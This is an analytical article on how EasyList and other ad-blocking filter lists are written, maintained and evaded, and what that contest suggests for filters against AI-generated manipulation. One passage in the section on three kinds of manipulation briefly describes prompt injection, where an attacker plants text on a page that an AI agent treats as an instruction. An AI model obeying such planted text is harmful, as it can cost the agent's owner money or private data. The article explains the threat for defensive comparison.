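# What the ad-blocking arms race predicts for filters against AI-generated manipulation

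## How does an ad blocker decide what to block?

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that keeps advertising off the web pages a person visits. Most ad blockers cannot recognise an advertisement by themselves, so they rely on filter lists, public text files of rules that volunteers write and update. EasyList is the most used list. Advertisers lose money when its rules work, so some evade them by changing their pages and servers until the rules no longer match. The volunteers then write new rules. Researchers have measured much of this contest, and it offers a comparison for filters against a newer problem, manipulative material that AI systems write or that people write to mislead AI systems.

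eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people used ad blockers in the last quarter of 2025, about 30% of everyone on the internet, with 629 million on mobile devices and 448 million on desktops. eyeo makes Adblock Plus and has an interest in a high estimate. It based the figure on its own data, other companies' figures and guesses about market share. It also counted anyone who had chosen a product that includes ad blocking, even a VPN, so the total covers many more people than use any one filter list.

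### What happens when a page loads

To load a web page, the browser first downloads a document in HTML, the markup language of the web. This document contains the addresses of other things to fetch, such as images, scripts, style sheets, and frames that hold further pages. The browser prepares a separate request for each. The site the person meant to visit is the first party, and any other server that supplies a piece of the page is a third party. Advertising and tracking companies have mostly worked as third parties. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that 92% of web pages embed at least one third-party tracker.

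The blocker checks each request before it leaves the browser. It compares the address, the file type and the domain of the page that needs the file with the network rules on its list, which specify the requests to block. If no network rule matches, the request goes out. If one does, the blocker looks for an exception rule that matches the same request. If it finds one, it lets the request through. Otherwise, it drops the request and the browser never downloads the ad.

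*Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes what an ad blocker removes as the set of items on a page that match any blocking rule, minus those that match any exception. A single exception can therefore let through an item that ten blocking rules would stop.

Some ads survive this stage because they involve no request of their own. As Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* explains, the site may write an ad into the same HTML as the article, and then there is nothing separate to stop. For these the list has hiding rules, which pick out an element of the finished page and make it invisible. Hiding is the weaker remedy. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, point out that a browser normally still fetches what it hides, so the reader gets a cleaner page but saves no data and gains no privacy. (Two of these three authors worked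 at Brave, which makes a browser with a built-in ad blocker.)

Blocking a script can break a page if the site's own code expects the file, so a rule can substitute an empty file of the right type. Adblock Plus can also run small pieces of its own code in a page to deal with ads that it can't block or hide. How freely an extension can do any of this depends on the browser. Under the older interface, the extension inspected each request itself, but under the newer one, as *Agentic AI* (2026) describes, it hands its rules to the browser, which limits their number and complexity.

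A person, not the software, judges whether something is an advertisement, and writes that judgement down beforehand as a pattern of characters. EasyList's volunteers also set the policy on what counts as an "ad". They aim to block advertising on English-language and international sites, but do not directly target a site's promotion of its own products.

### Reading the rules

A typical network rule looks like this:

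`||betrad.com^$third-party`

The two vertical bars tie the pattern to the start of a domain name. The rule matches requests to betrad.com and its subdomains, with or without encryption, but not requests to notbetrad.com or to addresses on other servers that contain "betrad.com" further along. The caret stands for one separator, which can be the end of the address or any character except a letter, a digit, `_`, `-`, `.` or `%`. Because a dot is not a separator, the rule does not match betrad.com.ar, a different domain that may have a different owner. The dollar sign introduces options. Here the option is `third-party`, which restricts the rule to requests from pages on other domains, so someone who types betrad.com into the address bar will still see that site.

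With the last option, the rule misses the script if a news site copies it onto its own server, because the request is then first-party and goes to a different domain. This does happen. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) found that about 8% of requests for scripts that handle probable first-party tracking cookies (142,036 of 1.7 million) went to the visited site itself.

The main choice in writing a network rule is how much it should match. A shorter pattern matches more, so it is harder to evade but more likely to block content that isn't an ad. The Adblock Plus guide starts with a rule that names a single image, `http://example.com/ads/banner123.gif`. That rule fails if the server names the file `banner456.gif` on the next visit. Replacing the number with an asterisk (`banner*.gif`) solves this. Shortening the rule to `http://example.com/ads/` blocks everything in the folder, and shortening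 it to `http://example.com/` blocks the site's articles along with the ads.

Exception rules exist largely to repair that second kind of mistake. Suppose a list contains the crude rule `adv`, which blocks any request with those three letters in its address. It will also block a page named advice.html. An editor can narrow the original rule, or leave it in place and add:

`@@advice`

The two at-signs mark an exception, and the rest is an ordinary pattern, so requests with "advice" in the address now go through while `adv` still blocks the other requests it matches. Exceptions can be far broader, such as `@@||example.com^$document`, which switches off all blocking on every page of example.com. They can also implement a policy rather than correct a mistaken block. Adblock Plus, for example, switches on the Acceptable Ads list by default, and this list lets through advertising that meets a standard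 for size, placement and behaviour.

For a hiding rule there is a recent example close to the subject of AI. In February 2026 the volunteers' file EasyList's *Anti AI Suggestions* contained this line:

`###gist-answers-widget`

In the rule `###gist-answers-widget`, the first two hash signs mean that the rule hides something. The rule applies on every site because no domain name comes before them. The rest is a selector in CSS, the language used to style web pages. In CSS, a hash sign means "the element with this identifier", so the rule hides any element whose identifier is `gist-answers-widget`. Another line in the same file applies only to www.google.com and hides an element with the identifier `Odp5De` if it contains the words "AI Overview".

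These rules remove machine-written text from a page by matching its container. Neither rule evaluates the answer itself, so neither could separate a good answer from a misleading one. The Google rule would stop matching if Google changed the identifier or the label.

### Where EasyList came from and how large it is

Rick Petnel created EasyList in the spring of 2005 for Adblock, an early extension. According to EasyList, he wanted a list that was "simple, effective, easy to understand [and] easy to edit". The next year, version 0.7 of Adblock Plus, a successor to Adblock, could process long lists of simple rules faster than regular expressions, which are more powerful but much harder to read. This helped Petnel, who had already been writing simple rules, and EasyList became the extension's top recommendation. In November 2006 the project moved its rules against invisible trackers into a sister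 list, now called EasyPrivacy. EasyList had about four million users by January 2009. Petnel died that April, and other volunteers took over.

The most detailed count of its contents dates from February 2019, when Snyder and colleagues found 71,217 rules:

| Type of rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules | 33,703 | 47.3% |
| Hiding rules | 31,389 | 44.1% |
| Exception rules | 6,125 | 8.6% |

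The list thus had one exception for every five or six network rules. Nearly half of it consisted of hiding rules, which did nothing to stop a download. More recent descriptions are less exact. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) says only that commonly used lists often hold tens of thousands of rules.

EasyList's use is harder to measure than its size. The trade publication Digiday noted some years ago that EasyList published no current usage figures. The best estimate comes from Alrizah and colleagues, who added up the active users of Firefox and Chrome extensions that used EasyList by default and got more than 173 million devices in the first week of January 2019. Chrome itself used patterns derived from EasyList to block ads on sites that broke an industry standard, so the list also affected people who had never installed a blocker.

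Only partial counts exist for 2026. In August, Mozilla's add-on site showed 10,869,832 Firefox users of Hill's *uBlock Origin*, a free blocker that applies EasyList by default. Chrome's store removed the extension on 31 August 2026, according to uBlock Origin's project page.

### How a complaint becomes a rule

A filter list soon stops working if nobody edits it, because the web keeps changing. EasyList stays useful through a feedback loop between people who browse the web and its list editors, the few people who can change the list. EasyList currently names four editors.

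The loop begins when someone sees an ad that should have been blocked, or finds that a video player or checkout button has stopped working. That person can post in the project's forum, open an issue on GitHub (a site where programmers share and track changes to files) or send an email. Some blockers also have a reporting button. Between November 2009 and December 2018, the forum collected 17,968 topics about missed ads and 5,272 about content the list had wrongly removed, according to Alrizah and colleagues.

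An editor then has to work out whether the list is at fault, and often it isn't. Some people who reported missed ads had adware, malicious software that inserted ads into pages after the blocker had filtered them. Other extensions can also interfere, so uBlock Origin's maintainers tell people to retry with all other extensions turned off before reporting a problem. If the list is at fault, the editor adds, narrows or removes a rule, or writes an exception. The uBlock Origin project prefers these fixes to go into EasyList, where users of every compatible blocker get them. For busy websites, it keeps the fix in its own list until EasyList has it.

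Finally, the blocker has to download the updated list. A line near the top of each list sets how often the blocker should download a fresh copy. In the list against AI suggestions, this line is `! Expires: 9 days`. A device that downloaded the list an hour before a correction could therefore keep using the faulty version for nearly nine more days.

A new kind of ad's exposure window is the time from its first appearance until users' devices block it. This includes the time it takes for someone to report the ad, an editor to update the list, and the device to download the update. An advertiser can avoid being blocked by changing addresses before the window ends. Correcting a list that wrongly blocks content involves the same delays. In those cases, Alrizah and colleagues found that an average of 2.09 days passed between a report and the corrected list, not counting the time before anyone complained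 or the time devices took to update.

Reports can also come from researchers. *SST-Guard* (2026) tested EasyPrivacy against a form of Google's visitor-measurement tool that sends its data through a server the website controls. The list blocked 93.5% of the requests, mostly through a few rules that match Google's default address path. Sites that had customised the path or encoded the data got past those rules, and the list blocked nothing on 166 domains. The researchers told the maintainers, who added rules for the gaps.

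### Counting the mistakes

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is legitimate content that it blocks, and a false negative is an ad that it misses. If a false positive stops a page or service from working, the damage is called breakage. Recall and precision measure a filter's overall performance. Recall is the share of bad items that it catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are bad.

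Suppose a browser prepares 1,000 requests, of which 200 are for ads. The blocker stops 190 requests, 180 for ads and 10 for ordinary content, so it makes 10 false positives and 20 false negatives. Its recall is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and its precision is 180 out of 190, or about 95%. Blocking every request would raise recall to 100%, but no pages would load and precision would drop to 20%.

Precision also depends on how common the bad items are. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests are for ads, the blocker catches nine of them at the same recall. It still blocks one in 80 ordinary requests, or about 12, so more than half of the requests it blocks are not for ads. To be equally precise, a filter for something rare needs a much lower false positive rate than a filter for something as common as web advertising.

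The 93.5% recall reported in *SST-Guard* is measured over requests, so a few busy sites with default settings can raise it. EasyPrivacy's recall was roughly zero for someone who mainly visited the 166 domains where it blocked nothing.

### Three kinds of AI-generated manipulation

The same measures apply to filters for material that AI has made cheaper to produce or newly worth producing. One target is AI-generated spam, meaning e-mails, reviews, comments or whole web pages that a language model writes in bulk and can reword for each recipient. A false positive here might be an honest e-mail in the junk folder. Another target is AI persuasion, where a chatbot's answer steers the person who asked towards a product or an opinion. If somebody has paid for the steering, it is a generated native ad, which is advertising that a language model writes into an otherwise ordinary answer. A false positive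 here might be a sincere recommendation. The third target is content that manipulates AI agents, which are AI systems that read web pages and messages and act for a person, for instance by buying a ticket. An attacker can plant text there that the agent treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. After a false negative, the agent's owner may lose money or private data, possibly without ever having seen the page that caused it.

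## How much work does it take to keep a filter list current?

A few volunteers do most of the work on EasyList, and they do it every day. Two studies, published in 2018 and 2019, measured that work over roughly the same nine years. Later research on filter lists relies heavily on both studies, but some of their basic numbers differ, mostly because they counted different things.

### Two studies of EasyList

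Snyder and colleagues began with EasyList's public edit history, which goes back to November 2009 and records who changed which rules. They then tested the list on the 5,000 most popular sites in a ranking by the company Alexa and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of its top million. Every day for 74 days, from 24 July 2018, an automated browser loaded each site's front page and up to three pages linked from it, about 30,000 pages a day. The browser recorded every request without blocking any, and the researchers later checked the requests against the current EasyList. They counted a rule as used if it matched at least one request. Two of the three researchers worked at Brave, which applies EasyList in its own browser and so benefits from a shorter list.

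Alrizah and colleagues rebuilt every version of EasyList from 30 November 2009 to 7 December 2018 instead of running such a crawl. They set aside versions that only reordered or tidied the rules, which left 55,607. They also collected 23,240 topics from the project's forum, each with at least one report of an error. They matched a report to a fix when an editor had replied with a link to a specific change, made after the report and within a day of the reply. This gave 5,284 reports with a confirmed fix, 3,700 about missed ads and 1,584 about false positives.

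The same team used archived copies of web pages to replay old false positives, and reproduced 570 of them. It also obtained traffic records for 6,903 ad-server domains to see whether visits fell after EasyList blocked them.

### Growth and turnover

EasyList grew from 3,250 rules in November 2009 to more than 73,000 in December 2018. The studies report roughly the same growth but very different numbers of changes that produced it.

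| Study | Rules added | Rules removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | 124,615 | 52,146 | 72,469 |
| Alrizah and colleagues | 534,020 | 448,479 | 85,541 |

Snyder and colleagues compared daily snapshots of the list because they had found that comparing every saved change overstated the number of rules affected. Alrizah and colleagues compared every version, so they counted some rules more than once when editors removed them and later put them back. If an editor adds a rule at nine o'clock, deletes it at ten because it breaks a page, and adds a narrower one at eleven, the version-by-version method counts two additions and one removal, while the daily method counts one addition. Neither paper reconciles its totals with the other's, so this may not explain the whole gap. In the larger count, additions minus removals also exceed the list's real growth by about 15,000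 rules, so some removals must have been lost when the researchers cleaned the data.

The daily count is the better guide to how much the list changed for its users. The larger count, about 160 additions and 136 removals a day, is probably closer to the editors' workload because it includes edits such as the ten o'clock deletion.

EasyList has since nearly stopped growing, but editing has sped up. Böttger and colleagues found 74,564 rules in the May 2024 version, only about 3,300 more than in February 2019. Snyder and colleagues had counted 93,858 commits (saved sets of changes) by early 2019, or about 28 a day. By May 2024 EasyList had announced its 200,000th commit, which implies an average of at least 55 a day since early 2019. Böttger and colleagues report 38,505 commits in the year to April 2024, or more than 100 a day.

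These comparisons are rough because the project keeps EasyPrivacy and several other lists in the same place, and the counts may not cover the same files. Commits also vary in size, from a single character to thousands of rules. In the Vietnamese regional list, 9,925 commits added or removed more than five million rules, an average of about 500 per commit, which is too many to edit by hand. Still, if a list hardly grows while its editors make more changes than before, most of their work probably goes into replacing rules.

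### Who does the work

Over the nine years that Alrizah and colleagues studied, 27 people edited EasyList. More than 6,000 people had registered on its forum, but Snyder and colleagues found that five contributors had made 76.87% of the commits and that about two thirds of contributors had made fewer than 100 each.

Digiday's *'Just four dudes'* reported in 2019 that four people, led by Ryan Brown, could change the list's rules. The project still names four people, including Brown under his pseudonym Fanboy, in a description reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. So the team has stayed about the same size while the number of commits has risen.

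Others offer finished changes, known on GitHub as pull requests. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / easylist / easylist issue stats* recorded 328 of these from 41 people in the year to early 2025, and the project accepted 250. The editors say they prefer a plain report, because they must look through the affected site anyway and a ready-made change can cause errors when they merge it. Writing the rule is thus often less work than loading the page, finding where the ad comes from, and checking that the new rule affects nothing else.

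Smaller lists depend on even fewer people. *Collaborative Domain Blocking* (2022) examined about 52 list projects on GitHub, mainly lists against malicious content, and found that most had very few maintainers and that updates took around a month. EasyList was among the busy exceptions. One person can keep a list going for decades if it is simple enough. Peter Lowe has maintained his since 1997, and it holds just over 3,400 domains, according to The Defenders Log's *27 Years of Defending the Web*. It blocks whole domains, so Lowe doesn't have to keep up with changes to page layouts.

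EasyList's editors have published little about their workload, but their instructions for complaints suggest that much of their mail comes from companies disputing rules. A company that wants a rule removed must identify the rule and explain why the policy does not cover it. The editors write, "No, we don't want talk," and promise to ignore anyone who keeps arguing after a decision.

*Youtube's Anti-adblock and uBlock Origin*, by Tan, gives a fuller account of the strain on uBlock Origin's volunteers, who write their own rules on top of EasyList. It covers the months in 2023 when YouTube kept changing how it detected ad blockers. Two volunteers handled the rules for YouTube, while others answered questions from users, many of whom had skipped the instructions or copied harmful rules from social media. Several gave up replying. One moderator deleted their Reddit account after people complained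 about an out-of-date post, and explained that their mother had been in hospital. Tan watched from outside the team and sympathised with it, so the account is partial, but it describes work, such as answering users, that a count of commits would leave out.

Distributing a filter list is also a burden. TechRadar's *Your adblocker could be facing a potentially big traffic problem* reports that a surge in downloads of EasyList triggered the attack defences of Cloudflare, which delivered the file. Cloudflare throttled the downloads and told the list's volunteers that serving a text file this way broke its terms.

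### What happens to a report

Of the forum's reports about missed ads, 29% received no reply and another 45% received exactly one. Alrizah and colleagues could confirm a fix for 20.6% and classed 20.8% as rejected or mistaken. The outcome of the rest is unknown, since an editor may have fixed the list without telling anyone.

Of the rejected reports, 62.8% lacked detail about the ad or the site, or came from people who never answered an editor's question. Another 15.4% concerned something that was not an ad or that an editor had already dealt with. About 8% came from people whose computers had adware, and a similar share belonged in another section of the forum. The researchers blamed much of this waste on the forum's design, which let people post without the information an editor needs.

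For the reports with a confirmed fix, the time from report to repair depended heavily on who had written in:

| Who reported it | Missed ads: reports | Average days to fix | False positives: reports | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | 853 | 1.80 | 530 | 2.37 |
| New forum member | 307 | 9.31 | 371 | 3.94 |
| Senior member | 749 | 6.42 | 160 | 2.31 |
| Ad-blocker developer | 99 | 16.30 | 83 | 1.80 |
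| Editor of another list | 603 | 2.65 | 105 | 1.65 |
| Veteran member | 751 | 5.34 | 255 | 1.95 |
| EasyList editor | 338 | 0.52 | 80 | 0.58 |

The paper's overall averages are 6.05 days for missed ads and 2.09 days for false positives. Each is the unweighted average of the seven group averages, so the 99 missed-ad reports from developers count as much as the 853 from anonymous visitors. Weighting the groups by their number of reports gives about 4.5 days for missed ads and 2.5 for false positives. Editors still repaired false positives faster, but the ratio is less than two, compared with almost three in the published averages.

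Missed ads reported anonymously took an average of 1.80 days to fix, with a standard deviation of 7.38 days, so most repairs must have been quick while a few took weeks. Editors fixed the problems they found themselves within about half a day, probably because they had already diagnosed them.

A disagreement can delay even an easy fix. Digiday found that filter-list editors often made small fixes within hours, but the car marketplace Autotrader UK waited nearly a week for its listings to reappear. One editor wanted the company to change its own code, which would have meant altering hundreds of thousands of pages.

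Recent figures look similar. Ecosyste.ms gives an average of six days to close issues opened on GitHub in the year to early 2025. That average leaves out issues that were still open, and the project had 593 open issues in October 2024.

### How many rules do anything?

Snyder and colleagues found that 90.16% of EasyList's network and exception rules matched nothing in 74 days. About 5% matched something on an average day. One rule from September 2010, which blocks images and certain other files whose addresses contain `.com/ads/`, matched 748,330 times.

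*The Mounting Cost of Stale Ad Blocking Rules*, by Vastel, Snyder and Livshits, reports that 201 rules did 90% of the blocking in a smaller crawl in July 2018. Böttger and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a far larger sample, using nine lists combined. In their data, 93% of rules went unused, the 100 most often matched rules accounted for 80% of all matches, and the top 1,000 accounted for 99%.

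Many of the unused rules probably still match things people encounter, because the crawl covered only a small part of the web. Half of the crawled sites were a random sample of 5,000 from the 995,000 ranked below the top 5,000. If a rule was written for one site in that range, the crawler had about a one in 200 chance of visiting that site.

The crawler also never logged in, and it went no deeper than one link from the front page. It ran on Amazon's servers in the United States, which some websites block or treat differently. Of the 10,000 sites, 400 never responded. Snyder and colleagues left out hiding rules, partly because these behave differently as people interact with a page, so the 90.16% doesn't apply to the 44% of the list made up of such rules. The results could also be off in the opposite direction, because the browser blocked nothing and advertising scripts could request further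 ads that a blocker would have prevented.

Editors added 2,202 network and exception rules during the crawl, about 30 a day. Of these, 208 (9.45%) matched at least once, almost the same proportion as for older rules. But the new rules that matched did so 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 for the old ones.

The researchers suggest that EasyList had already dealt with the most troublesome material. A few very broad rules also raise the average for older rules. If 6.14 is a simple mean over the roughly 3,800 older rules that matched, the `.com/ads/` rule alone contributes about 2.6 of it. Without that rule, the older rules would still have matched about five times as often as the new ones.

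A day's work by the editors therefore made little visible difference to the average visitor. This is weaker evidence against the work than it seems, because the crawl measured what each new rule added to a list that people were maintaining. Nobody has measured how fast the list would decay if they stopped. Some of the new rules replaced old ones that advertisers had evaded. Counting matches also gives a harmless banner the same weight as a malicious script.

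### Why old rules stay on the list

EasyList's editors remove rules slowly. Half of the rules they removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. In May 2017 the list contained 104 duplicate entries for domains of a single advertising network, which the editors didn't remove until March 2018.

Part of the difficulty is that deleting a rule brings no obvious reward. Vastel and colleagues observe that the benefit of adding a rule is easier to measure than the harm of removing an old one. When someone complains about an ad, the editor adds a rule and the ad disappears. When an editor deletes a rule that seems unused, nothing changes if the guess was right. If it was wrong, an ad comes back somewhere the editor may never look.

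The information needed to tell which rules are still used is on users' own devices. In May 2014, *Filter Hit Statistics Tool* (trev, 2014) proposed that Adblock Plus ask volunteers to send in anonymised counts of how often each rule matched, so that the project could identify rules with almost no use. People who browsed privately or cleared their history would have had no useful counts to send, and it would have been awkward to explain to people who installed an ad blocker for privacy why it collected data about browsing. The code for the browser was under review for more than three years, and by then Firefox was abandoning the type of extension it was written for. The project closed the proposal as rejected in December 2017.

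Deleting everything that a crawl fails to match has side effects. Snyder and colleagues tried a version of EasyList with only 3,259 frequently used rules. Pages contacted almost 18,000 more third parties than with the full list, because some useful network rules had gone. The short list also blocked slightly more requests than the full one, because it had lost exceptions as well. (Some of the difference may be chance, since the browser happened to make 3.5% more requests in that test.)

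In one proposed compromise, the blocker checks the frequently used rules before it sends a request and the remaining 35,000 or so just afterwards. If one of the remaining rules matches, the blocker moves it into the first group, so the unwanted item gets through only once. This kept more than 99% of the full list's coverage and cut the delay before each request by 62.5%.

Removing the EasyList rules that hadn't matched in a crawl saved little time on a desktop computer. Vastel and colleagues needed 51.2 seconds to check 200,000 addresses against all of the list's network and exception rules, and 8.0 seconds with only the rules that had matched. That saves about a fifth of a millisecond per address, or 22 milliseconds on a page that makes 100 requests, which few people would notice.

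Safari on an iPhone compiles a blocker's rules in advance, translating them into a form it can search quickly, and recompiles them after every update. Snyder and colleagues found that an iPhone X took 0.24 seconds to compile 1,000 rules and 7.4 seconds to compile 40,000. The older iPhone 6s took 11.62 seconds to compile the longer list. Apple's system also accepted no more than 50,000 rules at the time. EasyList's network rules and exceptions used about 40,000 of those, which left little room for a second list. This most affected people who read mostly in languages other than English, since they often need a regional list alongside EasyList.

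Dead exceptions waste space and also create a security risk, because an advertiser can take over an abandoned domain that the list still lets through. Editors seem to have given these exceptions more attention. Alrizah and colleagues found that editors cleared out obsolete exceptions 82 times in nine years, removing 353 domains.

### Lists for other languages

Separate volunteers maintain regional lists for the sites that EasyList does not aim to cover. *Blocked or Broken?* (2022), a paper on detecting broken pages, summarises earlier research that found many of these lists in worse condition than those for widely spoken languages. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019) addressed this by generating extra rules automatically.

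Böttger and colleagues found a more mixed picture. The regional lists they checked had 18 contributors on average, ranging from two for Bulgaria to 62 for Scandinavia, and most received regular updates. To see what the updates achieved, the researchers loaded 1.8 million pages from servers in nine countries and checked 207 million requests against EasyList and eight regional lists. They first removed any rule that a regional list shared with EasyList, to count only the regional list's own contribution.

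The regional lists' contributions varied greatly and had little to do with their length. The Japanese list had 5,633 rules of its own and matched 14.3% of the requests on an average page, slightly more than EasyList. The French list had 20,393 and matched 2.6%. The lists for China, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates each matched less than 1.3%. Adding the Israeli or the Emirati list to EasyList raised the number of matches by less than 3%, even though the method counted a request twice if both lists matched it.

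The paper claims that only three of the lists worked best in the region they were written for, and it asks whether volunteers should work on EasyList instead. That claim rests on the raw number of matches, and American pages contain far more advertising and tracking than most others. The French list matched 251,974 requests when a server in France loaded popular French sites and 594,850 when a server in the United States loaded popular American ones, so by that measure it did better abroad. But EasyList's matches rose from 907,988 to 6,644,538 between the same two samples. The French list therefore caught 28% as many requests as EasyList in France and 9% as many in America. The Norwegian list shows the same pattern more strongly, with 21% at home and 4% in America, while the German list did do worse at home, with 25% there and 45% in America. On these figures several regional lists do specialise,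 and merging them into EasyList would lengthen every user's list with rules that matter mostly in one country.

More volunteers might not improve the weak lists either. Böttger and colleagues found no correlation between the number of requests a list matched and its community size, number of commits, or number of rules added or removed. But they compared only a handful of lists, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

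## How do advertisers get past the lists, and how often does it work?

Filter lists match the addresses of requests and the names of page elements. An advertiser can therefore evade a rule by serving the same ad from another address or renaming its container. Most of the evasion researchers have recorded is this simple. Some advertisers instead use delivery channels that ad blockers don't check. Some websites detect that a blocker has removed their ads and then turn the user away.

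### Changing the address

Snyder and colleagues looked for address changes in their 74-day crawl. They took the rules that editors added during the crawl and kept for at least 14 days, then checked whether the files those rules blocked also appeared at other addresses. They matched files by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. They ignored files smaller than 50 kilobytes, because many sites use identical logos and tracking pixels.

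| Change | Times seen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | 1,612 | A script moved from c.betrad.com to c.evidon.com |
| Banner size removed from the address | 176 | `160x600` disappeared from the address of a lottery ad |
| Move to the first party | 84 | A file on cnn.com moved from ssl.cdn.turner.com to cdn.cnn.com |
| Advertising word removed | 73 | `/images/ad/ubex-20.png` became `/images/gen/ubex-20.png` |

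Each change defeats a rule that depends on text that the change removes from the URL. The file on CNN's site had matched `||turner.com^*/ads/`, which only applies to URLs on turner.com, so the rule failed once CNN served the file from its own domain. The lottery ad had matched a rule for URLs containing `_160x600_`, the dimensions of a common banner.

Two moves make up 684 of the 1,612 domain changes. In 499 cases a file moved from pagead2.googlesyndication.com to google.com, and in 185 cases from cs03.etcodes.com to cs03.et-cod.com. The second move looks like deliberate evasion, since a person would hardly notice the difference but a rule naming the old domain no longer matches. Google's move is harder to interpret because Google owns both domains and could have had other reasons. The researchers inferred evasion from the change of address and had no direct evidence of motive. They could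 also have missed some evasion, because they matched files by hash and changing one character in a file gives it a new hash.

Some advertising networks routinely switch to new domains. Alrizah and colleagues found that the number of ad-server domains and IP addresses on EasyList rose from 505 in 2009 to 15,500 in January 2019. One network, PopAds, accounts for 8,541 additions after September 2016, or roughly ten a day. Some networks automatically generated random domain names, and EasyList's volunteers and Adblock Plus developers responded with programs that watched particular websites for new ad servers.

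A site can also keep the domain and change the rest of the address. The same study found 644 websites that had changed the path to their ads after a rule blocked it.

### Changing the page or the channel

Hiding rules are open to the same trick, because a site can rename the element that holds an ad or give it a random name on each visit. EasyList has rules against this that look inside an element instead of relying on its name. One of them hides any element of the class "outer" on Facebook that contains a link with the letters "ad" in it. Alrizah and colleagues found only 15 websites that randomised their elements, and 57% of these rules were for Facebook.

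Other advertisers avoided ordinary requests by using a script to receive ads through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets a server send data without a further request. From 2016, EasyList blocked 291 websites and 137 ad servers for using WebSockets.

Some advertisers also used WebRTC, browser functions meant for video calls and other real-time connections. EasyList listed 220 websites and 139 ad-server domains for this, and the network Uponit alone used 136 WebRTC domains. Adding a line to a text file was not enough to stop these ads, so EasyList and Adblock Plus had to wrap the browser function that opens WebRTC connections in their own code.

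In May 2018, EasyList began using another kind of rule, which tells the browser to refuse advertising scripts that sites write directly into their pages. It applied this rule to 142 websites within six months. It also introduced a rule type for ads that sites disguised as background images, and used it on 40 websites.

One method, the "tab-under", opens a clicked link in a new tab and redirects the old tab to an advertisement. Users reported it in May 2015, and EasyList still could not stop it when the study appeared in 2019, although Chrome had blocked it by then.

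EasyList listed between 40 and 291 websites for each method it could block, while PopAds alone accounted for more than 8,500 domains. Building the new channels probably cost advertisers more than changing domains, but the channels took longer to counter because someone had to extend the ad blocker before an editor could write a rule.

### What happens after EasyList lists an ad server?

Snyder and colleagues found no sign that advertisers usually evaded new rules. If evasion were common, the list would block a file when the rule arrived and then block it less and less as the file moved elsewhere. Across the files they followed, blocking did not generally return to its level before the rule.

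Alrizah and colleagues seem to have found a weaker effect. They used Alexa's estimates of daily traffic to ad-server domains and compared 30 records from before each domain was listed with 30 from after. Only 61% of the 1,400 domains they tested showed a statistically significant effect. But in a larger set of 6,903 domains, 52% had no recorded traffic three days after EasyList listed them.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Snyder's crawler checked whether rules matched requests but blocked nothing, so its results don't measure how many people visited an ad server. Alexa's estimates covered people with and without ad blockers, and a rule only affects people with one. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) cites a measurement in which 18% of American users had an ad blocker. If that share applied to an ad server's visitors, a rule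 that worked perfectly would cut its traffic by about a fifth. A drop of that size could easily fail a significance test on 30 noisy records, so the other 39% of domains did not necessarily evade the list.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the 52%. If four in five visitors have no blocker, a rule cannot by itself reduce a domain's traffic to nothing. The paper's data suggest that the networks were abandoning the domains, though the paper attributes the three-day timing to EasyList's update cycle, which was then four days. EasyList had listed 84% of the silent domains on the day their traffic began, which the paper explains by the networks' use of randomly generated names. About 3,000 domains, or 44% of the whole set, therefore appeared, went onto the list and fell silent within days. A network that generates names in bulk has probably replaced each of them.

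When a domain goes silent, the list may therefore have worked, or the advertiser may have moved to a new domain, which is a normal step in evasion. People with ad blockers are exposed for as long as each replacement stays off the list. Automated monitoring shortened that time by listing many domains on their first day.

The test of 1,400 domains left out most of this activity. A domain needed 30 records before it was listed and 30 after, so one that lasted only a few days could not qualify. The 61% figure therefore describes longer-lived ad servers, whose owners replaced them less often.

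In *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019), Drazner, Jonker and colleagues tracked individual filter rules over time. They saved pages from the 5,000 most popular websites every day for 120 days in 2017 and tested each day's pages against that day's EasyList. For every rule that had matched on a site at least once, they recorded whether it still matched there as it aged. The share that still matched fell by about 0.13% a day, or roughly 10% over 75 days. Older rules showed no clear decline, but that group was smaller and varied.

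The researchers took the decline as a sign that websites and advertisers respond to new rules. Some of it must have other causes, since sites also redesign their pages and change advertising suppliers. As a partial check, the researchers pointed to Nano Defender, a smaller list aimed at anti-adblock scripts, whose rules showed no decline. This check is weak because they had enough data for only about 45 days, over which a loss of 0.13% a day would add up to just 6%.

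Even if evasion caused the whole decline, after two and a half months about nine in ten rules still worked on the sites where they had matched. This fits Snyder's result. Most advertisers apparently did nothing when a rule blocked them, while a few changed addresses constantly. None of the three studies measured how many ads a person with a blocker saw, so they do not give a success rate for evasion.

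### A few networks do most of the evading

The clearest evidence of concentration comes from changes to element attributes, the names and other properties that hiding rules match. Alrizah and colleagues found 553 cases in which EasyList replaced a rule because a site had changed an attribute. These cases involved 311 websites, about 88% of them clients of one advertising network, Yavli. Yavli's clients also made up 47.6% of the 644 websites that changed the paths to their ads.

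The researchers found these cases by looking for versions of EasyList in which an editor removed an old rule and added a new one for the same site. This method misses evasion that editors didn't notice or didn't answer in a single edit. It would also overstate Yavli's share if editors watched Yavli especially closely.

Ownership of the listed domains was even more concentrated than the paper claims. Its text says that seven advertising networks held about 20% of the ad-server domains on EasyList in January 2019. Its table gives these numbers:

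| Network | Domains added | Domains removed |
|---|---|---|
| PopAds | 8,541 | 38 |
| Propellerads | 910 | 2 |
| Yavli | 338 | 6 |
| Uponit | 207 | 1 |
| Hilltopads | 155 | 3 |
| Tag adservers | 47 | 2 |
| Admiral | 47 | 4 |

That leaves 10,189 domains on the list, or 66% of the 15,500. PopAds alone would account for 55%. Twenty percent of the list would be 3,100 domains, far fewer than the table shows for PopAds, so the text and the table can't both be right. The paper does not explain the difference.

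PopAds needed thousands of domains because each one soon stopped being useful, while a network that never evaded the list might have needed only one. A network with more domains therefore didn't necessarily show more ads, but it did make more work for the list's editors. A program that tracked PopAds' new domains could deal with more than half of all the ad servers on the list.

### Detecting the blocker

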